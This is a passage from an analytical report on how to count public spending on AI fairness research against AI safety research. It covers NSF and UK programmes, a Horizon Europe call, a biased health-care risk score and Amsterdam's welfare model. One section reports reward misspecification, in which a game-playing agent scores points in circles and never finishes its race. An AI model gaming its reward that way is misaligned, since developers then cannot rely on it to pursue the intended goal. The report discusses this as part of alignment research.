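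These examples support the claim of shared methods for a minority of the awards. In the 2022 cohort, the Harvard and Dallas projects are the clearest cases, and their listed amounts total about $950,000, or 15% of the $6.26 million listed for all 13 awards. That is a rough lower estimate, since a general training method from one of the correction projects might also be useful for language models. None of the 34 titles or summaries mentions keeping an agent within its authority, so the only reason to count these awards under the narrow definition is that their methods might transfer to research on control.

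### Public money, private money and the year to put it in

Henry Kautz, then a division director at NSF, told Nextgov (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, 2021) that NSF and Amazon would each provide about $10 million to the fairness programme over three years. The safety programme had a similar planned total of $20 million, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy and about $15 million from NSF. NSF therefore planned to put about 50% more of its own money into safety than into fairness, and to award it over two years instead of three.

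| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | about $20 million over three years | $20 million over two years |
| Public part of the plan | about $10 million | about $15 million |
| Who received the partner's money | the universities, directly from Amazon | NSF, which passed it on |
| What NSF's award records should include | NSF's share only | NSF's and the partner's money |

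The third row matters because an analyst could either leave out Amazon's money by mistake or count it as public spending. Amazon paid universities through its own contracts or gifts. NYU's *National Science Foundation, Award IIS-2040898* divides the funding for one $1 million project on fairness in public-sector decisions into a $625,000 NSF grant and $375,000 in unrestricted gifts from Amazon. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the agency's listed budgets exclude Amazon's part. An analyst who wants public spending can therefore use those listings as they stand, but would overcount by using university announcements, which often combine the two sources, as in the University at Buffalo's *UB receives $800,000 NSF/Amazon grant to improve AI fairness in foster care* (2020).

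Open Philanthropy gave its money to NSF to regrant, so NSF's safety awards probably include it. An analyst who adds Open Philanthropy's grants to those awards would count the same $5 million twice. The partners' money is private and doesn't belong in a total of public spending, although one could argue that it followed public priorities because NSF chose the winners in both programmes.

Even the published lists of fairness awards don't count the same funding. The 2020 amounts total $7.6 million, which is what NSF had expected the round to cost, and include Buffalo's full $800,000, so they appear to combine NSF's and Amazon's money. The 2022 amounts total $6.26 million, although NSF (2022) announced up to $9.5 million for that cohort. The difference is probably Amazon's share. Adding the two lists gives about $13.9 million, which is neither public spending nor the full cost of the projects.

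Halving each joint figure wouldn't give NSF's actual contribution. NSF paid 62.5% of the NYU project and apparently about 66% of the 2022 cohort, so half of that cohort's $9.5 million would understate its contribution by about $1.5 million. The programme also seems to have exceeded its planned $20 million budget. If the 2020 and 2022 cohorts cost $17.1 million together, that budget would leave $2.9 million for the 11 awards of 2021, including $1 million for NYU's. The other ten would have averaged $190,000, far below the amounts in the other cohorts. Planned budgets are useful for comparing intentions, but spending totals should use award records.

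An analyst also has to decide how to assign grant money to years. The NYU project ran from February 2021 to January 2025, so its $625,000 NSF grant could be counted entirely in 2021 or as roughly $156,000 a year for four years. Either method is defensible if the analyst uses it for every grant. Mixing them can count one grant twice, once when NSF awards it and again when the university spends it.

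McAleese estimates spending on academic safety research in 2023 at $11 million. NSF announced no fairness cohort that year, so counting grants by award date would add nothing from the programme to that total. Spreading NSF's planned $10 million over three years would add about $3.3 million, or 30%, and including Amazon's money would double the addition to about 60%. If the FAS estimate of NSF's fairness funding is even roughly right, most of that funding came through other programmes.

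### After 2025

In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. It cited diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and misinformation as examples of subjects it would stop supporting, and within weeks had ended more than a thousand grants. Fairness research was an obvious target because many researchers promise in their abstracts to help underrepresented groups.

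The dates suggest that the Fairness in AI programme had little unspent money when the cancellations began. NSF made the programme's last awards in 2022, for up to three years, and the NYU project had already ended, though some universities may have had extensions. The award announcements predate the cancellations, so they don't show whether NSF cancelled any of the 34 grants. If the University of Connecticut still had money for its 2022 project on biased and false health information that harms minority groups, that grant was vulnerable on both of NSF's stated grounds. For any cancelled grant, an analyst should count only the money the university received.

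Courts disagreed about the cancellations. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers while their case, *Thakur v. Trump*, continued. In August a federal judge in New York refused a request from a group of states for a similar order against NSF. Later that month the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health keep withholding money from grants it had cancelled, reasoning that researchers probably had to seek that money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government. Under these preliminary rulings, a grant's survival could depend on which university held it and where its lawyers had sued, so a fall in fairness spending after 2025 wouldn't by itself show that researchers had lost interest.

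The administration also changed what federal agencies mean by bias when they buy AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order treats DEI as the main threat to both. Its examples of DEI in AI include distorting facts about race or sex and manipulating how outputs represent racial groups or the sexes. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts.

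Under NSF's fairness programme, adjusting a model so that it stopped showing every doctor as a white man would have counted as reducing bias, but a federal buyer applying the order might see the same adjustment as a source of bias. The two meanings overlap, because the order also lists discrimination by race or sex as a problem. But an analyst who searches federal records for "bias" now has to check which meaning each document uses. The order covers language models that agencies buy, but not research grants, parole scores or other narrow classifiers.

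As of late 2026, neither NSF programme is open to new proposals, and NSF has archived both pages. Some public money still goes to fairness research. Vishnu Boddeti of Michigan State University, who led one of the 2022 fairness projects, has a $1 million NSF grant that runs from August 2025 to July 2029, according to AI Analytics' *Fundamental Limits of Fair and Privacy-Preserving Healthcare Models*. He is studying trade-offs involving fairness and privacy in models that diagnose skin infections. NSF funds the work through its Smart and Connected Health programme, so an analyst who looked only at programmes with "fairness" in the name would miss it.

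## Bias research in British and European public funding

The British government has stated more directly than NSF where bias research belongs. On 14 February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The European Union funds bias research as part of "trustworthy AI". An analyst who totals AI safety spending by each funder's labels can therefore leave out a project in Britain and count a very similar one in the EU.

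### What the institute did about bias before 2025

A government spokesperson told the technology news site UKTN that "bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made a milder version of the claim in Parliament, saying that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025).

The spokesperson's claim doesn't fit the institute's first plans. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to explore all the risks of new models, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists societal impacts as one of four evaluation priorities.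 The six topics under it include biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The department also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

The institute went on to do some of this work. In one experiment, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career to each (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They kept a teenager's interests the same and changed the parents' occupations. When a teenager interested in French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, that fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested historian instead. The researchers chose career advice because bias there could plausibly affect what a person earns. They had prepared the test for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the institute cautioned that the summit demonstrations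 were not meant as robust research.

Bias seems to have become a lower priority well before the renaming, though. In the same report, the institute planned to focus next on how models affect users' minds and beliefs. A later list of the AI Security Institute's priorities still includes societal impacts, but gives manipulation and unsafe advice as examples, not bias. The spokesperson could fairly have said that bias was never the main priority, or that it had stopped being a priority. Anyone who defines safety research by the institute's stated remit would count the career-advice test in 2023 but exclude an identical test in 2026.

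In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, objected that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. He said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN that it was "simply incorrect" to treat bias and transparency as anything but key to safe AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warned that the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry could lead to superficial checks on military uses of AI. Her statement isn't about bias, so it doesn't support keeping bias in the remit.

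The spokesperson answered that the government "remains committed to tackling bias in AI". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The competition ended the following month, so it was a weak answer to Birtwistle. The government has also issued guidance on biased language models in *AI Insights*, but a count of research grants doesn't include guidance.

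### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

Innovate UK, the state innovation agency, opened a small competition called the *Fairness Innovation Challenge* in October 2023, offering up to £400,000 in total and £130,000 per project. The Open University reported 75 submissions. Four won, and together they received over £465,000, more than the original budget.

The UK government's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced* presented the awards as a boost to "safe, responsible AI development". An analyst relying on that phrase could have counted the money as safety spending, but would have had good reason to remove it after Kyle's letter.

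DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes an Open University project on software that alerts tutors to students who may need help. The team considered the kinds of mistake the software made and how serious each was, then chose two fairness metrics. The first, statistical parity difference, is the same measure as the gap in the loan program's approval rates. The second, equal opportunity, compares how often a model picks out the people it should in each group. The team found varying amounts of gender and disability bias across courses. Much of this project was value specification, since the researchers had to decide which errors mattered before they could measure bias.

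Researchers at King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. It did worse for patients with short medical records, and its training data underrepresented women. The researchers changed the model's design and built clinical guidelines into it. Clinicians then agreed with the improved model in about 90% of test cases, but this figure doesn't measure the gap in the model's performance between women and men.

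Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting shared £100,000, according to ACE (2024), a Home Office programme that uses both as suppliers. They asked language models to rank nearly identical CVs with different names and found racial and gender bias, though the direction of the bias depended on the job.

The Alan Turing Institute team used its fairness grant to test FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial news and reports. They found no significant disparity between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world. DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected bias, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The team did find a security flaw. Adding a strongly positive statement or a large number to a text could change the model's rating, and someone could use this to mislead investors.

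### The institute's own grant schemes

The AI Security Institute runs much larger schemes, two of which are described on its *Grants* page. Its Systemic Safety Grants funded 20 projects on what could go wrong as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets come to depend on AI. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts the total at about £4 million. That equals 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000 each, so it may be a ceiling rather than the amount awarded.

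The other scheme is the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* gives its budget as £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

The institute doesn't mention bias on its grants page, but it welcomes Challenge Fund proposals outside the priority areas. The dangers it wants researchers to study include the manipulation of AI systems and failures in financial markets. The Turing team's discovery about FinBERT fits that description well. If the team had proposed to look for ways to fool a financial model, they might have qualified for what the government calls security funding, so whether a project counts can depend on what its researchers expected to find.

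The Alignment Project is the largest scheme, with £27 million for 60 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Taken alone, the first two parts of this definition could cover a biased loan model. The official call, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, is narrower. It covers research on how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

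Much of the Alignment Project's £27 million may not be British or public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, private foundations and an Australian government department among the funders. The British public share can't be more than £21.4 million and is probably much less. It would also be a mistake to treat £27 million as a yearly budget. In February 2026 the government expected a second round that summer, but the AI Security Institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

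The three schemes total about £36 million, or at most £30.4 million without OpenAI's contribution. Adding the £465,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge would raise the first figure by 1.3% and the second by 1.5%. Excluding bias research therefore barely changes the total for these schemes, whereas adding NSF's fairness money to McAleese's academic figure more than doubled it. But the challenge isn't the only public money for bias research in Britain. In its founding plan for the institute, DSIT cited existing work on societal impacts in two research programmes, Bridging Responsible AI Divides and Responsible AI UK, and grants of that kind could add more to a British total than the challenge does.

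### The Horizon Europe call on bias

In 2021 Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, invited proposals on preventing bias in recommender systems, algorithmic decisions and surveillance. *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)*, published on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, explains that bias can enter through the training data, the algorithm or the way people interpret the results.

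Besides less biased models, the EU wanted the call to produce AI tools that improve digital inclusion for women and minorities, and to bring in more AI developers from underrepresented groups, according to the expected outcomes reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants. Under the Federation of American Scientists' rules, the inclusion tools would count as applications of AI, and the recruitment wouldn't count as fairness research. Counting the whole call as bias mitigation would therefore overstate the funding for it.

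According to CORDIS's *Combating AI bias in the labour market*, two projects began in November 2022. AEQUITAS, led from Bologna, is a three-year project to build a platform where developers can run controlled experiments to find and repair unfairness in AI tools. BIAS, led from Trondheim, is a four-year project to develop ways to find and reduce bias in software for hiring and managing staff. Leiden University, a partner in BIAS, confirms that its money came from this call. CORDIS also describes an EU project on discrimination by systems that rank or recommend people.

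*HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-24*, a summary from the Madrid university URJC, gives the expected EU contribution as €3 million to €3.5 million per project. At that rate, AEQUITAS and BIAS would together receive €6 million to €7 million, about 3% of the €206 million that Ideal-ist lists for the wider group of calls. If the project on ranking people received a similar grant, the total for all three would be €9 million to €10.5 million. These are estimates based on the expected contribution. Calculating the actual total would require adding up the net EU contributions that CORDIS records for each participant.

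Searching by name would confuse two separate projects called AEQUITAS. Citizens in Power's *AEQUITAS project* describes the one on race and gender bias in biomedical AI. An EU programme for citizens' rights funds it, and the partners train hospital staff and write policy recommendations. The money is for reducing bias, but little of it appears to fund research.

### Counting by label

The EU treats fairness as part of trustworthy AI. AEQUITAS's *Purpose and Scope* cites the EU's ethics guidelines, which set out four principles: fairness, prevention of harm, respect for human autonomy, and explicability (the ability to explain what a system does). An analyst could treat trustworthy AI as Europe's name for AI safety and include bias research in the total, or treat only "prevention of harm" as safety and exclude bias research.

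| Scheme | Amount | Who paid | Funder's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | over £465,000 | British government | Bias; outside the institute's remit |
| Systemic Safety Grants | about £4 million | British government | Safety and security |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | British government | Safety and security |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Governments, companies and foundations | Safety and security |
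| AEQUITAS and BIAS | about €6–7 million (estimate) | EU | Trustworthy AI |

Coefficient's CV project and the EU's BIAS project both look for discrimination in hiring software. Coefficient's £100,000 does not count as safety spending under the British label, but the €3 million or more for BIAS does if trustworthy AI means safety. If Britain and the EU each spent 30 million on control and 10 million on bias, safety totals based on these labels would be 30 million for Britain and 40 million for the EU. A reader would wrongly conclude that the EU spent a third more on safety.

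Comparisons over time have a similar problem. A fall in a British safety total could come from the new label alone, whereas a fall in US fairness spending after 2025 may mean that researchers lost grants. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, also broke up DSIT. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while research funding went to the business department. Spending totals by department would therefore change even if every researcher kept the same grant.

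Adding national totals together will also count the same money several times if each government claims the full cost of a shared programme. BIAS is led from Norway, which isn't in the EU but pays into Horizon Europe, and Canadian and Australian public bodies helped fund the Alignment Project.

An analyst can avoid most of this by reading the project descriptions and applying one written rule to all of them. Both hiring projects count under the broad definition, but under the narrow one each counts only if its methods would help with advanced AI. The case for including Coefficient's is clearer because its researchers tested general-purpose language models.

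## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Before applying any written rule, an analyst has to judge whether repairing a biased score counts as value specification. The best case that it does comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial risk score that rated Black patients lower than equally ill White patients. They traced the bias to the choice to predict cost instead of illness, and removed most of it by changing that choice.

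### What the score was for

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Predicting who will benefit most is hard, so health systems assume it will be the patients with the greatest needs, and developers try to predict need.

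Obermeyer says in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* that the health system in the study ran the algorithm three times a year and automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. It gave doctors background information on their other patients above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolment.

The model's inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The developers chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Spending was a proxy label because it stood in for need, which the programme was meant to address. This choice was common. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted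 cost.

### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders can rarely examine how commercial algorithms work, but this team had the model's inputs, scores and objective, along with each patient's later spending and health. They could therefore check the same score against both outcomes.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar health-care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the score where the hospital began to put patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

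Both results can hold because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients' care costs $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or leaving work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but their data can't separate these. Whichever of these reasons apply, a model that predicts spending accurately will underrate Black patients' needs, and making it more accurate wouldn't help.

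Suppose Ann and Beth are equally ill, but Beth lives far from a clinic and half as much is spent on her care. Carol is less ill than either. The model predicts the spending on each woman to the dollar.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $12,000 | 1 | joint 1 |
| Beth | 4 | $6,000 | 3 | joint 1 |
| Carol | 2 | $8,000 | 2 | 3 |

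Ranking by cost puts Ann well ahead of Beth, although they need the same help. If the programme has two places, ranking by cost gives them to Ann and Carol, while ranking by illness gives them to Ann and Beth.

### What changing the label achieved

The study's best-known figures describe the share of selected patients who were Black, not the share of Black patients who got help, although the paper's abstract can be read that second way. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

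The 46.5% figure is best taken as a measure of how large the gap was, not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used illness counts from the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital has in advance. It also exchanged only White patients for Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off stayed there.

A second experiment shows more directly what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

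| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group accounted for less of the total spending, but a programme like this saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. The illness model did almost as well as the total-cost model on those costs.

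The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers hoped to build the improvement into a later version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* points out that the researchers named neither the algorithm nor its developer. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether hospitals ever received the improved version.

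### The same mistake in an AI agent

Safety researchers worry about a similar mistake, reward misspecification. A developer rewards an agent for something easier to measure than the intended goal, and the agent does well on the measure but badly on the goal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, where points were a proxy for winning much as spending was a proxy for illness. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel warns that broad goals are so hard to specify that an agent will probably optimise a proxy, and that even an almost correct proxy could lead to disaster at its optimum.

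Gabriel treats choosing values as part of alignment. He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people like later. The training method may limit which values they can choose. For example, an agent that maximises a reward fits moral theories that add up good outcomes more easily than it fits theories built on rights. Learning values from human behaviour doesn't avoid the need to choose, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour to use and whether people might be behaving badly.

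Medical spending reflects human behaviour, in this case who went to a doctor and what the doctor ordered. A model trained on it reproduced an inequality that its developers apparently never intended. To replace spending as the training label, the researchers had to decide that need should determine who gets a nurse. They also had to accept a count of conditions as a measure of need, even though it gives kidney failure the same weight as an underactive thyroid. They had to choose a fairness metric as well, since the usual ones can conflict.

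However, the researchers made fewer value choices than this may suggest. The algorithm's stated purpose was already to find patients with complex health needs, so the researchers were mostly holding its makers to their own goal. That is still value specification, but it is closer to Gabriel's technical problem than to his normative one.

Other writers on alignment also treat the case as part of their field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists it among real examples of value misalignment. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that a misspecified objective can create an alignment problem even in a system that isn't an agent in any rich sense, which partly answers the objection that a risk score can't be misaligned because it doesn't plan. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field,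 reports that research on which values to build in is rarer than technical work and has seldom led to practical procedures, though the health-care study offers at least one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The boat-racing agent found a loophole through trial and error, whereas the risk model was trained on hospital records in which spending already did not match need. A more powerful model would have predicted the same spending slightly better. With an agent, greater ability can make the problem worse, because the agent may discover new ways to earn its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Fixing a static label teaches researchers little about that problem.

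The repair was also unusually simple, because the researchers could look up the label, measure the harm and replace one column of data. Developers train language-model agents on vast amounts of text, then on human ratings and rewards from many kinds of task, so there is no single column to replace. Even if all those signals were right, an agent might learn to pursue something else. Gabriel and Ghazavi make the related point that an agent that infers its goals from examples can appear to behave morally while nobody knows exactly what it has learned.

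One part of the method might carry over. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that auditors can detect a badly chosen label without examining the model's internals, by comparing the model's scores with the ideal target. That works on any system, provided the auditors can measure the ideal target independently. In the health-care case they had diagnoses and blood tests, but nobody has equivalent records for everything a general agent might do.

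The study also weakens one argument on the other side, that a risk score is safe because a person can overrule it. Doctors had the final say over most enrolments but did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference the researchers' test couldn't distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

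Supporters of counting this research have a good reply to the doubts about agents, which is that someone must first choose a target for an agent, just as for a predictive algorithm. An agent that faithfully kept a hospital's spending down and never exceeded its authority would be under perfect control, but it could still turn away sick people who had spent little, because better control can't fix a badly chosen goal.

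This reply places the study well within the broad definition of AI safety. It is weaker under the narrow definition, because predicting illness instead of cost doesn't make any agent easier to control, and choosing that target depended on medical knowledge that is of little use elsewhere. The experiment of training the same model on several plausible targets and comparing the results could be useful in other settings.

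### Later research on labels

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. It also seems to be common. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on their work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes their conclusion that algorithms "aimed at the wrong target" are far more common than another category of bias they describe. Their evidence comes from practical experience rather than a survey of a representative sample.

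*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies the playbook's advice to concentrate on what an algorithm predicts and worry less about its inputs. It returns to the same health-care problem and supposes that a hospital can train a model only to predict cost. It compares a model that uses everything known about a patient at enrolment with a simpler one that uses current health but leaves out past spending and demographics. The paper concludes that when developers have only a proxy label, leaving out some inputs can make a risk score both more accurate and fairer.

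A label based on diagnoses may also be biased. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health, so doctors miss more of their cases, and a model that predicts diagnoses will underestimate their risk. The same problem could affect the count of chronic conditions in the 2019 study, where Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, compared with 4.94 for White patients) despite being sicker. If so, the true gap in illness was larger than the researchers measured.

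Even perfect records of illness wouldn't be quite the right target, according to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023). A doctor may want to know how ill someone would become without treatment, but the records show how ill people became with the treatment they had. A patient who stayed well because of good care would look like someone who never needed it. No choice of label completely solves this. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) call such problems "target variable bias" and use causal diagrams to distinguish them.

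### Who paid for the study

A search of public spending would miss the 2019 study. The study acknowledges a grant from the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation, a private non-profit organisation. The foundation's page for *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of High-Risk Care Management through Machine Learning* lists the study and three other papers under a grant of $54,432 for 2016, so the study's share may have been smaller.

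The project summary describes models to identify patients likely to become "high users" of health care and to predict who would respond well to extra help. It doesn't mention bias or fairness. The foundation files the grant under "Health Equity" as well as "Cost & Quality", but an analyst who read only the summary would class it as an application of machine learning to medicine. Under the Federation of American Scientists' rules, it would then count as neither fairness nor safety. The researchers' work with the manufacturer wouldn't appear in a count of grants either, because they did it unpaid.

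Some of the later research probably did use public money. NSF's public-access repository holds a copy of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, which suggests that an NSF grant supported it.

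## Amsterdam's welfare model and the choice between fairness measures

Between 2019 and 2023, officials in Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. The health-care researchers had removed most of a score's bias by replacing a bad proxy label, but the Amsterdam officials kept their label and tried to spread the model's mistakes evenly across groups. They chose a fairness metric, adjusted the model until it passed, and tested it on real applicants. New gaps between groups appeared, and the city abandoned the project.

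Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. The city gave the reporters the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

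### What Smart Check did

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

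Smart Check was a narrow classifier that calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 as "investigation worthy". The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the facts it uses, so that staff could see what had raised a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

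The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check's developers left out gender and nationality and avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They also consulted the Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates, and dropped age after the panel objected to it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) covers the panel's part in the project.

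The first version was still biased. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results by gender, age, nationality and parenthood. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city's caseworkers tended to do the opposite, wrongly investigating more women and more Dutch nationals.

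### Four ways to compare the same mistakes

"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things. The table gives four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags (statistical parity requires this to be equal) | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
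| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with sound applications (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

Either group could argue that the model was unfair to it. Flagged applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong if they were Dutch, but among all applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were more likely to be flagged.

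The city chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted every group to bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

The city's measure has a drawback because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people whose applications were faulty. Suppose half of one group and 40% of another file faulty applications, and the model wrongly flags 15% of each whole group. The groups are equal by the city's measure, but someone with a sound application has a 30% chance of a needless investigation in the first and 25% in the second. An applicant who filled in the form correctly might reasonably care more about that chance.

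### Why no model could pass every test

The best-known argument over such measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings were correct and connected.

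Northpointe's standard was predictive parity: of the people a tool rates high risk, the same share in each group goes on to reoffend. ProPublica looked at error rates. Equal false positive rates mean that of the people who don't reoffend, the tool rates the same share in each group high risk. Four quantities, calculated separately for each group, connect the two standards:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
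- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means equal PPV.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool rates high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool rates low risk.

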